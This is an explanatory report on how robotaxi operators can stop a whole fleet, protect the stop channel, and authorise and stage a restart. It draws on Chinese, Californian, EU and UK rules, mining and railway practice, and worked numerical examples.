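The standard, GB 44721-2026, is now final. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial guide with a disclaimer that it is not authoritative, gives the date of issue as 30 July 2026. Tang and Zhou (2026), in *自动驾驶系统安全要求国家标准发布*, report for the state news agency Xinhua that the standard should take effect on 1 July 2027. The standard covers passenger and goods vehicles at Level 4 and at Level 3, where a human driver must be ready to take over.

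TechNode lists remote assistance among the subjects of the final text. The industry ministry's summary, in ITHome's *我国首部 L3/L4 智能网联汽车自动驾驶系统安全要求强制性国标正式发布，2027 年 7 月起实施*, mentions rules for when a minimal risk manoeuvre starts and how the car carries it out. It also includes a requirement that the system be at least as safe as a qualified and attentive driver. Neither account quotes the clause on lost links, which may have been reworded since June.

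Much depends on what counts as a reasonable strategy. A car that loses its link and brakes in the middle lane of a ring road has technically dealt with the problem by itself, but an attentive driver whose phone lost its signal would not stop there. The draft therefore seems to weigh against a heartbeat system that stops cars immediately when the signal is lost, but it leaves room for one that gives them time to find a safe place.

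According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*, Shanghai rules in force since 30 October 2026 also require a company to send staff to an immobilised driverless test or demonstration vehicle within 15 minutes. A small crew could meet that deadline for one car. In an outage on the scale of Wuhan's, the company would have to send people to about 100 cars at once, and if the invented fleet stopped, to 1,000.

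### A permission that lasts ten minutes

A drive permission works like a heartbeat, but the car can go longer without a signal before it stops. Suppose each car in the example fleet holds a permission that lasts ten minutes, and the centre renews it every minute. When the link fails, the last renewal is at most a minute old, so the car has between nine and ten minutes left. If the link returns within nine minutes and the car requests a renewal at once, it can keep driving. If the link stays down, the permission lapses and the car stops within ten minutes of its last renewal.

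For a permission of length T, renewed at intervals of r:

- the car can ride out any outage shorter than T − r
- an unreachable car has to stop within T of its last renewal

A longer permission causes fewer false stops but lets an unreachable car drive further. To put numbers on this, assume that the whole fleet loses its link once a month during service hours. Assume also that these outages last two minutes on average and follow an exponential distribution, in which short outages are common and long ones rare. With every car out at 15 miles an hour, the results are:

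| Length of permission | Renewed every | Furthest an unreachable car drives | Furthest the whole fleet drives | False fleet stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 1 second | 0.04 miles | 42 miles | About 11 a year |
| 2 minutes | 12 seconds | 0.5 miles | 500 miles | 4 or 5 a year |
| 10 minutes | 1 minute | 2.5 miles | 2,500 miles | One in about 10 years |
| 30 minutes | 3 minutes | 7.5 miles | 7,500 miles | Practically none |

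The ten-second permission is effectively a heartbeat signal. By the earlier estimates, a needless stop of the whole fleet causes between 0.019 and 0.47 serious injuries, so 11 a year would cause between 0.2 and 5. The ten-minute permission reduces this to at most 0.05 serious injuries a year.

The added risk comes from the miles that cars drive after the centre has tried to stop them. If the driving system makes a dangerous error every 1,000 miles, and one error in ten causes a serious injury, 2,500 of these miles would cause 0.25 serious injuries on average. The cars drive these extra miles only if the link is down when the centre needs it. With 24 minutes of outage a year, this would affect about one stop order in 11,000, as long as outages are independent of the danger.

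But they may well be related. A bad server update could send out a faulty map and then crash the link, or an intruder could block stop orders on purpose. The time limit is mainly for such cases. The exponential distribution also probably understates how often long outages happen. An operator should use its own outage records, and it might choose five minutes if its network is good.

Cars also lose contact one at a time. At 30 miles an hour, a car takes two minutes to drive through a mile-long tunnel. If the tunnel has no coverage, a ten-second heartbeat would stop the car inside, but a ten-minute permission would let it get through.

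#### Combining the permission with a command

Ten minutes is far too long to wait when the centre can reach the cars, so the operator should also send a broadcast command and rely on the permission only for cars that don't receive the command. If 2% of the invented fleet is out of contact when the order goes out, those 20 cars might drive up to 50 miles in total, compared with up to 2,500 miles for the whole fleet if the operator used the permission alone.

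The centre should keep repeating the stop order, as the AutoRally base station does, so that a car leaving a tunnel receives it at once. It must also stop renewing permissions for the cars it has ordered to stop. Otherwise, any car that receives renewals but not the order will keep driving.

A car can use the ten minutes to get to a better place:

| Time left on the permission | What the car does |
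|---|---|
| More than 7 minutes | Drives normally |
| 7 to 2 minutes | Takes no new trips and leaves freeways, tunnels and elevated roads |
| Less than 2 minutes | Pulls over at the first free space |
| None | The override brakes the car in its lane if it is still moving |

At 45 miles an hour, a car can travel 3.75 miles in the five minutes in the second row, which should get most cars off an urban ring road. If a lost link was the cause in Wuhan, that much driving time would have kept many of the cars out of the middle lanes. It would not have helped if the driving systems had failed.

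Some cars would interrupt a trip after seven or eight minutes without contact, even though the outage was about to end. A car that parks before its permission expires can continue when the centre renews the permission. Once the permission has expired, the car should stay where it is until it receives a restart authorisation. Otherwise, an unreliable link could make hundreds of cars stop and start repeatedly.

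#### Where to put the timer and the servers

The timer should be in the override, because a faulty driving system might not act when the permission lapses. The override also needs its own receiver, because a software failure in the main computer can block stop orders that pass through it. The timer should count from when the centre issued the permission, not from when the car received it. Otherwise, a message delayed by five minutes would let the car keep driving for five minutes too long.

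If the servers that issue permissions fail, the whole fleet can stop. Having two sets of servers in different places, either of which can renew a permission, makes this less likely. But if one set loses contact with the operations centre, it may keep renewing permissions after staff have ordered a stop. It should stop issuing them if it has received nothing from the centre for, say, three minutes. The worst-case delay in stopping a vehicle then rises from 10 minutes to 13.

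In normal service, 1,000 cars request a total of about 17 renewals a second. When the link returns after an outage, they might all request one at once and overload a server that has just recovered. Each car should wait a random few seconds before sending its request.

### Stop systems in mines and on railways

Mining companies have run driverless haul trucks since 2008. ISO 17757 is the international safety standard for autonomous earth-moving and mining machines. People who work near the trucks commonly carry a radio transmitter with an all-stop button, such as Caterpillar's A-Stop, which halts the autonomous machines around them. The trucks also typically stop when they lose contact with the control system, so mines use both a stop command and a heartbeat signal.

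A mine can use such a sensitive system because the site is closed to the public and a stopped truck mostly costs money. A robotaxi operator has more reason to copy the rule for resetting a stop than the heartbeat. Under the machinery standard IEC 60204-1, resetting an emergency stop must not start the machine, only allow someone to start it with a separate command. In a robotaxi fleet, cancelling the stop order or restoring the link should not by itself set the cars moving.

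Railways can send a warning to one area without stopping the whole network. On European lines that use the digital radio system GSM-R, a driver or signaller can make a railway emergency call, which takes priority over other calls and reaches the trains in a set area within seconds. The drivers then slow down or stop as their national rules require. A robotaxi has no driver to judge whether to slow down or stop, so it has to rely on its preloaded list of places where it must not stop.

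#### Warning other vehicles after a crash

In *Mitigating Catastrophic Failure at Intersections of Autonomous Vehicles*, Dresner and Stone (2008) simulated a local stop order at an intersection without traffic lights. Before entering, each vehicle must reserve the space and time it needs through a computer at the intersection, called the intersection manager. Vehicles pass so close together inside the intersection that they have to ignore their own collision warnings.

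In each run, the researchers made one vehicle stop suddenly and counted how many others crashed during the next 60 seconds. They then added two safety measures. Once the manager registers a crash, it rejects all new reservations and broadcasts a warning. A vehicle that receives the warning starts reacting to its own sensors again and, if it has not yet entered the intersection, stays out even if it has a reservation.

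| Average number of vehicles in a crash, all autonomous | Three lanes each way | Six lanes each way |
|---|---|---|
| No safety measures | 27.9 | 90.9 |
| No new reservations, and no vehicle receives the warning | 2.63 | 3.23 |
| No new reservations, and 60% receive the warning | 1.89 | 2.69 |
| No new reservations, and all receive the warning | 1.36 | 1.77 |

On the larger intersection, refusing reservations accounts for 98% of the improvement. A reservation works much like a drive permission, because a vehicle without one stops even if nobody can reach it. Without the warning, collisions build up as if there were no safety measures for about three seconds after the crash, until the first vehicles without reservations stop short of the intersection. Adding the warning reduces the damage, measured by the squared speeds of the colliding vehicles, by roughly another half.

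These numbers are a poor guide to how many crashes a warning would prevent among today's robotaxis. Robotaxis watch for obstacles in an intersection, so a pile-up of 90 vehicles is far less likely. The simulation also assumes that the manager learns of the crash immediately, but learning of it quickly is often the hardest part.

In Dresner and Stone's design, a warned vehicle brakes only if a collision is imminent. They argue that if every warned vehicle braked at once, some that would have cleared the intersection would stop inside it, where others could hit them. For a fleet-wide stop, this supports letting a car leave an intersection before it stops, unless its driving system can't be trusted to drive even that far.

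### Protecting the stop channel from misuse

A channel that can stop 1,000 cars is an obvious target for attackers. In late August 2023, someone without authority sent radio signals that stopped about 20 trains in north-western Poland. The trains' brakes worked as designed, but the old radio system had no way to check who had sent the signals. Nobody was hurt and traffic resumed within hours, though more unauthorised stops followed elsewhere in the country over the next few days.

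Railways have good reason to make an emergency stop easy to send, because a driver who sees an obstacle on the line has no time to log in. Robotaxi operators have less need for a channel that accepts stop orders without a login, because a member of the public who sees one car in trouble can press a button in that car or call the company. Neither the button nor the call should be able to stop the whole fleet.

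Besides sending a false stop order, an attacker could block a genuine one, keep renewing permissions that the centre wants to lapse, or release cars that should stay where they are. The last three attacks are more dangerous when the driving system is faulty, because they keep the cars moving.

#### Authentication

Dresner and Stone suggest a coded emergency signal to prevent fakes. Today an operator would use digital signatures. The centre signs each order with a secret key, and the override checks the signature with a matching public key, which can verify orders but can't create them. A thief who takes a car apart therefore learns nothing that would help to stop the others. If all 1,000 cars shared one secret password, a thief could extract it from a single car and use it to stop the rest.

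Each order should also carry a serial number and the time of issue, so that nobody can record a genuine order and reuse it later. The override should reject and report any order that fails these checks, but it should not stop the car in response, or an attacker could halt the fleet by sending orders with bad signatures.

The operator should use separate keys for stopping cars, renewing permissions and releasing stopped cars, and keep all of them off the servers that assign trips. An intruder in those servers then can't renew permissions, so the fleet will still stop once the centre withholds them.

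Signatures don't protect against jamming. Someone who blocks the radio signal in a district for ten minutes can stop every car there, and with a heartbeat, a few seconds of jamming would be enough. The ten minutes at least give staff time to notice that cars in one area have lost contact, and give the cars time to park.

China also has a mandatory vehicle cybersecurity standard, GB 44495-2024, which *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* describes as covering external connections, communications and software updates. These general requirements help, but an operator still has to decide who may send a stop order and to which cars.

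#### Who may send an order

The sample list of triggers lets one authorised person stop the whole fleet. Requiring two people would protect against a stolen password or an angry employee, but would delay the stop. If the second person takes 20 seconds to confirm, the fleet drives another 83 miles. At one dangerous error per 1,000 miles, that adds an expected 0.008 serious injuries, which is less than even the low estimate for a needless fleet stop. But at four in the morning it might take five minutes to find a second person. The fleet would then drive another 1,250 miles, with an expected 0.125 serious injuries.

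A workable compromise is to let one person order a stop from a console in the operations centre, using a physical key, and to require two people for an order sent from anywhere else. A password stolen over the internet would then not be enough to stop the fleet. Two people should always have to approve changes that make a stop harder, such as lengthening the permission, removing names from the authorised list or disabling an override.

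#### Limits on what an order can do

Each order should name a group of cars and one of the listed ways to stop. It should have no field for steering or speed commands, so that someone who steals the key can halt cars but not drive them. An operator in 30 cities should have a separate key for each city, so that one stolen key exposes only one city. Stopping the cars everywhere would then take 30 orders, which a computer can send in seconds if the operator has prepared for it.

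Limits on the number of cars each order can stop are harder to justify. A limit of 200 would reduce the harm from a forged order, since 200 stopped cars would block fewer streets and prompt fewer phone calls than 1,000. But it would also slow down a genuine order, and an intruder who could send one order could probably send five. A limit is more useful for automatic triggers that guard against slowly developing dangers, because staff have time to approve the next 200.

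#### Keeping a record

The log should show who sent each order, when, to which cars and why. Each car should send one report when it has received the order and another when its wheels have stopped, because a car can acknowledge an order and keep moving. After a minute, the centre can list the cars that have not confirmed a stop and send staff or police to their last known positions.

The operator should keep the log off the servers that carry the orders, so that an intruder who breaks into those servers can't also erase the log. Each override should also store its own copy, with the time of the last renewal and the reason for the stop. After Wuhan, records like these could have shown within hours whether the cars stopped because they lost the link or because their driving systems failed.

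## Who may authorise a restart, and on what evidence

*Safety of machinery* (ISO 13850, 2015) and IEC 60204-1 both require that resetting an emergency stop not restart the machine. The stop lasts until a person deliberately resets it, and no start command works before then.

In a robotaxi fleet, the people who may cancel a stop under the sample list of triggers can take only the first step towards a restart, because the cars still need a restart authorisation before they drive.

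### Resetting the stop

Someone should find out why a machine stopped before anyone resets it. *Intended resetting*, a guide from the emergency-stop switch maker IDEC, quotes the ISO 13850 clause that requires every machine's instructions to say this. In a fleet, engineers should copy the logs from the overrides and identify what triggered the stop before anyone cancels the stop order.

*When the emergency stop is operated on a machine*, by the safety-equipment maker Pilz, addresses whether a factory control room may reset many machines at once. It says that the reset has to happen at the device where the stop began, and only after the hazard has gone. For robotaxis, this suggests that the operations centre may cancel its own fleet-wide stop order, but not the stops that individual cars' overrides made. If 12 of the 1,000 cars had already stopped because their overrides detected something,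 cancelling the fleet order should make only the other 988 eligible to restart.

IDEC also describes how workers who enter a danger zone together each put a personal padlock on the emergency stop and keep the key, so nobody can reset the machine while a colleague is still inside. A fleet operator can do the same in software. If the safety chief has stopped the fleet over a braking fault and the security chief over a suspected intrusion, each should be able to remove only their own hold. The cars stay stopped until every hold is removed and every override has passed its self-test.

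### Three decisions after a stop

Clearing a blocked street, putting one car back to work and reopening the service need different people and different evidence.

| Decision | Who makes it | Evidence needed | What the car may do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move a stopped car out of the way | Remote assistance staff, or police and firefighters at the scene | A look around the car and, after any contact, under it | Travel up to 100 yards at walking pace, then hold still again |
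| Let one car resume | Remote staff or a technician, depending on the fault | The cause affected only that car or that spot, and has gone | Return to service under its group's limits |
| Return the fleet to service | The safety chief and the head of operations together | A complete restart record | Enter a release layer |

A car blocking a fire-station exit has to move before anyone knows why the fleet stopped. The override should therefore release the car for one short move and then hold it again, so that a remote worker can clear the exit but can't put the car back in service by mistake.

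EU Regulation 2022/1426 sets a comparable limit. If a fully automated car's manual mode is only for maintenance or for use after a minimal risk manoeuvre, the car may go no faster than 6 km/h (about 4 mph) in that mode. A person outside the car may steer it by remote control, but only from within 10 metres and with the car in sight. At 6 km/h, a car covers 30 metres in under 20 seconds, but each car needs someone in it or nearby, so a small crew could not clear 1,000 cars quickly.

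Letting one car resume puts it back in traffic with passengers, so staff first have to show that the problem was limited to that car. They can do this for a flat tyre once a technician has changed it, but not for a misread closure sign, because every car runs the same software. While a fleet-wide stop covers a group of cars, none of them should resume individually, even if it appears to be working properly.

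#### Why one person should not decide for the fleet

The head of operations loses money for every hour the fleet stands still. Suppose the invented fleet earns $20 a ride, so a day's stop costs about $400,000 in fares. Suppose there is also still a 10% chance of a defect that causes a dangerous error every 10,000 miles, and that one error in ten seriously injures someone. If the fleet restarts, there is about an 8% chance that the defect seriously injures someone on the first day.

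Restarting under those conditions results in an average of 0.18 serious injuries that day. But the manager who restarts saves the fares and, about eleven times out of twelve, sees nothing go wrong that day, which can make the decision look sound and encourage the manager to repeat it.

A safety chief who loses nothing from a long stop can keep the fleet off the road for too long. Some passengers who can't get a robotaxi will travel instead in cars with tired or drunk drivers. The safety chief should be able to refuse a restart, but should then have to state in writing what evidence would change the decision. If someone was seriously hurt, or if engineers have not found the cause, an outside assessor should replace the head of operations as the second signatory.

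Both signatories need the raw evidence. The California State Assembly reports claims that Cruise paused its video of the 2023 crash before the part where the car dragged the pedestrian. A signatory who sees only an edited clip or a summary could miss something just as important.

### When staying and moving are both dangerous

Most rules and research on minimal risk manoeuvres cover only what happens until the car stops. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, look at what happens next. They list nearly 30 reasons for a car to stop, including a failed power supply, flash ice and misbehaving passengers. For five of these, groups of up to eight people drew trees of yes-or-no questions leading from the stop to its possible outcomes.

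The best decision depends on where the car is as well as why it stopped. It may be safer to leave a working car on the hard shoulder of a freeway than to send it back into fast traffic. Staff have a strong reason to move a car that is standing in a freeway lane, but the radio link could fail halfway, a damaged car could swerve into a faster lane, and drivers who expect the car to stay still may be confused when it moves.

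Kröger and Brettin also describe a case in which both options are unacceptable, because the car is in a dangerous place and moving it could easily hurt someone. They give no rule for choosing and warn that the decision could raise legal problems. They mostly suggest ways to avoid the dilemma, such as keeping cars off roads where a stop could lead to it, or letting a car limp a little further before it stops.

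Staff must still choose whether to move the car, and the right choice can depend on how soon help will come. As an invented example, suppose that a car stopped in the middle lane of an elevated road has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious crash for every minute it stands there, and that moving it to the edge carries a one-time risk of 1 in 200. Moving the car is safer if it would otherwise stand there for more than five minutes. If police can close the lane within three minutes, the car should stay where it is. The operator should decide in advance who makes this choice, so that it does not fall to whichever remote worker receives the request.

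The trees contain no probabilities, and Kröger and Brettin cover only private cars. They note that a fleet raises further problems, such as whether several cars would fit on the same hard shoulder. They also point out that remote staff get most of their information from the stopped car's own driving system. After a fleet-wide stop, that system may be the suspected cause, so the override should also send staff readings from its own sensors.

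### What a restart record contains

A restart authorisation should leave a document that an investigator can check a year later. This example is invented.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Trigger | In three cars on different streets, within eight minutes, the override called for braking and the driving system did not brake. All 1,000 cars pulled over at 2:06 p.m. |
| Cause | Found. Software version 8.2 can ignore a stationary object for up to a second after a lane change. The logs of all three cars show this. |
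| Fix | Return every car to version 8.1, which does not contain the changed code. |
| Test result | In replays of the three events, version 8.2 failed each time and version 8.1 braked in time. Version 8.1 also braked in time in 600 other recorded lane changes. |
| Remaining doubt | The failure rate of version 8.1 could still be as high as 0.5%. Nobody knows why the tests of version 8.2 missed the fault. |
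| Signatories | The safety chief and the head of operations, by name, with the time of each signature |
| Limits imposed | First release layer only, at reduced speed and off freeways. The authorisation lapses after 24 hours. |

The 0.5% comes from a statistical shortcut called the rule of three. After n independent tests without a failure, the true failure rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. With 600 tests, that is 3/600, or 0.5%.

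The replays are the best evidence in the record, because engineers reproduced the fault and then made it disappear. Clean test miles are much weaker evidence. If a defect appears once in 10,000 miles, a test car has a 90% chance of driving 1,000 miles without encountering it, even if the fix did nothing.

The form should allow "cause not found" as an entry, because staff under pressure will otherwise write down a guess. A fleet can sometimes restart without a known cause, for example by returning to an older software version with a long clean record, but this helps only if the fault came with the update. If the cause could be in a shared map or a server, the older version may not help, and the fleet should stay stopped or restart under much tighter limits.

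A regulator may keep some restrictions in place even when the cause is known and quickly fixed. After Pony AI's 2021 crash, NHTSA accepted that the company had corrected the faulty code immediately. The California State Assembly reports that the DMV had reinstated the company's permit by late 2022, but only for driving with a safety driver on board.

The cars can supply part of the record. The EU regulation requires the driving system to log every minimal risk manoeuvre, every request to remote staff and every input from them. Each entry includes the time (accurate to one second), the position, the software version and, where appropriate, the reason. The regulation does not require the name of the person who approved a restart, so the operator has to add it.

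### Releasing 1,000 cars with 20 staff

After the two signatories have approved a restart, someone must check that each car can safely pull away. A child may be standing in front of it, or a passenger may have left a door open. Every car needs this check, even if only 50 return to passenger service on the first day, because the other 950 have to be moved off the street.

Suppose that the operator has 20 remote staff and that each check takes two minutes:

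time = 1,000 cars × 2 minutes ÷ 20 staff = 100 minutes

The average car waits about 50 minutes. If each check takes five minutes, the whole job takes more than four hours. Finishing in half an hour at two minutes a car would take 67 staff.

Staff also have to answer the phone, and California now requires companies to answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds. If five of the 20 staff only take calls, the other 15 need 133 minutes to clear the fleet. The operator can't easily hire more people for an event that may happen once a year, but it can choose which cars they check first. If 50 cars are in traffic lanes, on rail crossings or at fire-station exits, the 15 staff can check those in under seven minutes.

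#### Individual, batch and automatic release

| Method | How it works | Time for 1,000 cars | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | A person checks the cameras and log of every car | 100 minutes | Tired staff approve cars without looking properly |
| Batch | Software sorts the cars, and staff check the doubtful ones and a sample of the rest | About 15 minutes | One wrong decision releases hundreds of cars |
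| Automatic | Each car drives off when its own checks pass | Seconds | The checks may share the fault that caused the stop |

The batch figure is based on a case where software finds nothing wrong with 900 cars and flags 100. Staff check the flagged cars and 45 of the others, and these 145 checks take 20 people 14.5 minutes. If the software has missed a problem in 5% of the 900, the sample has about a 90% chance of including at least one affected car. If the problem affects only 1%, the chance falls to about 36%. Sampling can therefore show that the sorting software is badly wrong, but it will often miss a rare danger, such as a person sitting against a wheel.

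Cars can be released in batches if they stopped only because the centre told them to. A car should always be checked individually if its own override stopped it, it touched something or it lost track of a person nearby. This follows the factory rule that a stop is reset where it began. Automatic release is reasonable when a car has parked after briefly losing its link and its drive permission has not expired. Cars should not be released automatically after a suspected software fault, because the decision would be left to software that may be faulty.

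#### Approval by habit

Individual checks can fail too. Each of the 20 staff would check 50 cars in 100 minutes. If 2% of the cars should not move, each worker sees on average one dangerous scene and 49 harmless ones. After 40 identical approvals, a worker can easily press the button before looking. Kröger and Brettin expect more errors when heavy demand suddenly follows a quiet spell, as happens in a fleet-wide stop.

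The centre can measure how often staff wrongly approve a restart by mixing in recorded scenes in which the car must not move. With one recording for every ten real cars, the work takes 110 minutes instead of 100 and produces 100 test results. If staff wrongly approve ten of the recordings, they have probably also released about two of the 20 cars that should have stayed stopped. A shift leader who sees the first few mistakes can slow the work down or order second checks.

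The screen can also have a field for the number of people within 2 metres of the car, instead of only an "approve" button. Filling it in takes a few seconds longer, but staff have to check the area around the car to do it.

The two signatories can develop a similar habit if each assumes the other has read the logs. Each should write the "remaining doubt" entry before seeing the other's version. If the entries differ, the signatories should discuss the difference before the fleet moves.

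### California's powers to stop and release cars

California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, adopted in April 2026, gives the regulator several powers of its own over the fleet, which take effect at different speeds.

| Measure | When it takes effect | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Restriction on fleet size, area, hours or driverless use | Immediately if the DMV finds an imminent hazard | The company submits data on how it has addressed the problem, and the DMV is satisfied |
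| Ordinary suspension | After 30 days' written notice | The DMV is satisfied that the company has dealt with the problem |
| Immediate suspension | At once, for listed reasons such as an imminent hazard or misrepresented safety information | The DMV is satisfied, or ends the suspension after a hearing |
| Emergency geofence | The company must direct its cars to leave or avoid the area within two minutes | The time set by the emergency official runs out |

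The restriction is the most useful of these for a gradual return because, like the freeway order against Waymo, it can leave part of a service running. The California DMV announcement of the rules also mentions limits on speed and weather. The department must lift the restriction once it is satisfied, but the article does not list the data a company must submit or set a deadline for the department's answer.

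A company can challenge an immediate suspension by requesting a hearing within five days, and the DMV must hold one within 21 days of the request. The suspension stays in force in the meantime, and at the hearing the company has to show why the suspension should end. An operator could adopt the same burden of proof internally, so that the people who want to restart the fleet have to justify it, and the fleet stays stopped if they can't.

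Counsel Stack's *California § 38751* (2024), a page on a legal-research site, reproduces the part of AB 1777 that took effect in July 2026. Remote staff must now be able to immobilise a car, and also to let an emergency official move it or move it as the official directs. The DMV may reinstate a permit only if the company certifies that it complies with these duties and with the 30-second rule for phone calls. An operator that kept dispatchers on hold, as Waymo did during the San Francisco blackout, would have to fix its staffing before it could regain a lost permit.

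The statute also requires the official's geofencing message to include an initial duration based on a reasonable assessment of the emergency. The official may extend it. According to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, the department changed its draft wording on duration after commenters objected that it went beyond the statute.

When an order to keep out of an area expires, cars may enter again without any further decision. This automatic release is usually acceptable because the danger was in the street, not in the cars. But a fire can last longer than estimated, and a busy official may forget to extend the order, so a careful operator would call the official before sending cars back in.

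The article has no rule for who inside a company approves a restart after the company itself orders a stop. If an operator halts 1,000 cars at noon and finds the cause by two o'clock, it decides who signs off on the restart.

### The rules in Europe and at the UN

The EU regulation covers each vehicle separately. A car may leave its minimal risk condition only after an on-board operator, a remote operator or the driving system's self-checks have confirmed that the cause of the manoeuvre is no longer present. After a traffic accident, one of these must confirm that the car is in a safe state.

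Self-checks alone are poor evidence after a fleet-wide stop, as Pony AI's faulty diagnostic code showed. Kröger and Brettin report that the stricter industry standard, ISO 23793-1, always requires human interaction before a car resumes. An operator in the EU should follow that standard whenever it suspects a fault in the driving system.

If the safety concept relies on a remote operator, the EU also requires cameras that show the operator the cabin and the car's surroundings. It does not specifically require a view under the car, where the pedestrian in the Cruise crash was trapped.

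*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481*, which mainly concerns automated parking, amended these rules in March 2026 but left the conditions for leaving a stopped state unchanged. It also restates the existing EU limit for driverless vehicles, 1,500 registrations of each vehicle type a year, and begins to lift it for cars that park themselves. A robotaxi company could still build the invented fleet within one year's limit.

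In Germany, a technical supervisor, the *Technische Aufsicht*, decides about an individual car. As Kröger and Brettin describe the German rules, the supervisor checks a stopped car's proposed manoeuvres and accepts one. If the car requests an alternative, the supervisor must suggest one, and the driving system checks it before the car carries it out. That check protects against a careless supervisor, but it works less well when a fault in the driving system caused the stop. Swiss rules are narrower. If the driving system can't move the car away, only a driver on site may.

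Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a company responsible for how each authorised vehicle drives itself, and requires a licensed operator for journeys when nobody on board is in charge of the vehicle. The government can vary, suspend or withdraw an authorisation. Much of the Act depends on detailed regulations, and in 2025 the government aimed to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027.

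A UN working party endorsed a draft regulation on automated driving systems in January 2026 and sent it to the UN's vehicle-standards forum, WP.29, which planned to vote on it that June. Such regulations set the conditions for approving a type of vehicle. They can require a safe way to stop and a sound process for handling faults, but the operator and the national regulator would still decide whether to restart a particular fleet.

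## Releasing vehicles in layers at limited speed

The decision to restart can be wrong because engineers gather most of the evidence for it while the cars stand still. In the sample restart record, the invented fleet goes back to software version 8.1. If that version had the same fault, 1,000 cars would drive 15,000 miles with it in the first hour, while 50 cars would drive 750. Starting with a small group gives the operator time to notice the mistake but leaves most of the fleet parked.

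### Dividing the fleet

The first cars to return should be those least likely to repeat the fault, or those that would do the least damage if they did. Which cars these are depends on why the fleet stopped.

| Divide by | Suits a stop caused by | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Software version | A faulty update | An older version may have the same fault |
| Hardware | A bad batch of sensors or brakes | Repairs can mix old and new parts in one car |
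| Area | A map error, or a local network failure | A quiet district has few difficult situations |
| Road type | A defect confined to freeways | Trips take longer |
| Hours | Glare, darkness or night roadworks | Cars that drive only by day never meet the night hazard |
| Passengers or none | A fault whose effects are still uncertain | Cyclists and pedestrians are no safer |
| Safety driver or none | An error that a person can see and correct in time | The driver may not be watching, as in the Uber crash |

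An operator needs an accurate list of what is installed on each car. Waymo had one for its freeway recall of 3,871 vehicles. According to NHTSA, the company identified them by their software and by whether they could drive on freeways without a human driver.

Within these limits, the operator should choose the cars at random. If staff pick the newest cars, with clean sensors and fresh brakes, the results will be better than the rest of the fleet can match. If 600 of the 1,000 cars have one generation of sensors and 400 have another, a layer of 50 should have 30 cars with the first and 20 with the second.

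A layer can also be too safe to show whether the original problem is fixed. If the fleet stopped because cars drove into closed freeway lanes, a month on surface streets won't show whether they would do it again. Eventually a few cars have to encounter the hazard again, preferably with safety drivers on board and only at a few chosen locations.

### A plan for 1,000 cars

This plan is invented, and it assumes the fleet stopped because of the fault in the sample restart record, in which cars could ignore a stationary object after a lane change.

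| Layer | Vehicles and top speed | Roads and hours | On board | Shortest stay | Miles in that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 at 25 mph | One district, streets with limits up to 25 mph, 8 dry daylight hours | Safety driver | 3 days | 18,000 |
| 2 | 150 at 25 mph | Similar streets across the city, all service hours | Nobody | 4 days | 108,000 |
| 3 | 400 at 35 mph | Streets with limits up to 35 mph | Passengers | 7 days | 504,000 |
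| 4 | 1,000 at 45 mph | Everything except freeways and other roads with limits above 45 mph | Passengers | 14 days | 2,520,000 |
| 5 | 1,000, of which 100 may use freeways at up to 65 mph | All roads | Passengers, plus a safety driver in the 100 freeway cars | 14 days | 2,520,000 |
| 6 | Full service | All roads | Passengers | – | – |

The mileages assume the fleet's usual average speed of 15 mph, which is high for cars limited to 25 mph. Full service returns after six weeks at the earliest. At $20 a ride and about 20 rides per car per day, the fleet loses roughly $4.5 million in fares over the first four weeks, most of it in the first week, when no car carries passengers.

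Each move to the next layer needs a stage gate. The one between the first 50 cars and the next 100 might look like this:

| Entry | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Exposure | At least 3 days, and 6,000 lane changes near a stationary object |
| Events that close the gate | Contact with a person, a failure to brake for a stationary object, or a takeover by a safety driver that prevented a crash |
| Events with a limit | No more than one unexplained override stop |
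| Tests away from the street | Version 8.1 brakes in time in every replay of the three original events, including variations in speed and position |
| Signatories | The safety chief and the head of operations |
| Going back | Any event that closes the gate stops all 50 cars |

The limit on override stops is based on the expected number of false ones. The whole fleet makes about 2.3 false override stops in 12,000 vehicle-hours. The first layer drives 1,200 vehicle-hours in three days, so it should make about 0.23. The chance of two or more false stops in that time is about 2%, so two or more override stops would justify an investigation.

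#### The rule for going back

Moving the fleet up a layer takes two signatures, but any one authorised person should be able to move it down, and it should move down automatically when any event on the list occurs. The operator also has to decide in advance how far back the cars go. Moving down one layer is sensible if the new limits caused the problem, but not if it could also happen under the old ones. If a car on a 35 mph street fails to respond to a parked van, going back to 25 mph would leave cars with the same defect on the road, so all cars running that software version should stop.

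A fleet that has gone back to an earlier stage needs a new restart record, explaining what the last one got wrong, before it advances again. A week without incidents isn't a reason to advance, since the conditions that expose the fault may not have come up. If the same problem sends the fleet back twice, an outside assessor should replace the head of operations as a signatory.

### Why 25 miles an hour

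A car's kinetic energy rises with the square of its speed. Compared with its energy at 25 mph, a car has almost twice as much at 35 mph, more than three times as much at 45, and nearly seven times as much at 65.

A pedestrian's risk of death rises steeply with impact speed. Hussain, Feng and colleagues combined earlier studies in a 2019 review and estimated the risk at 5% at 30 km/h (19 mph), 10% at 37 km/h (23 mph), 50% at 59 km/h (37 mph) and 90% at 80 km/h (50 mph).

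A vehicle's height also affects how likely it is to seriously injure a pedestrian at a given speed. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, in *Vehicle height compounds dangers of speed for pedestrians* (2024), estimated that a car of typical height striking a pedestrian at 27 mph has about a 30% chance of causing serious injury, compared with about 62% for a typical pickup truck. An operator should therefore set a lower speed limit for any tall vans in its fleet.

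These are speeds at impact, which braking reduces. If a person steps out 10 metres ahead, the override stops a car travelling at 15 mph in time. It slows a car travelling at 25 mph only to about 21 mph before impact. A car travelling at 35 mph hits the person at about 34 mph, because it covers most of the 10 metres before the brakes act. On the review's figures, the risk of death is about 8% for the car travelling at 25 mph and nearly 40% for the one travelling at 35 mph.

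A 15 mph limit would be safer than 25 mph for the first layer, but a car that slow is hard to use on any street with through traffic. A car limited to 25 mph can keep up with other vehicles on residential and many downtown streets.

The override sets a second speed limit. If it has only medium-range radar, that limit is 47 mph, so the sample plan allows 45 mph before the freeway layer. If a sensor fault caused the stop, the operator should recalculate the limit from the sensors that are still reliable.

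#### What slow cars cost

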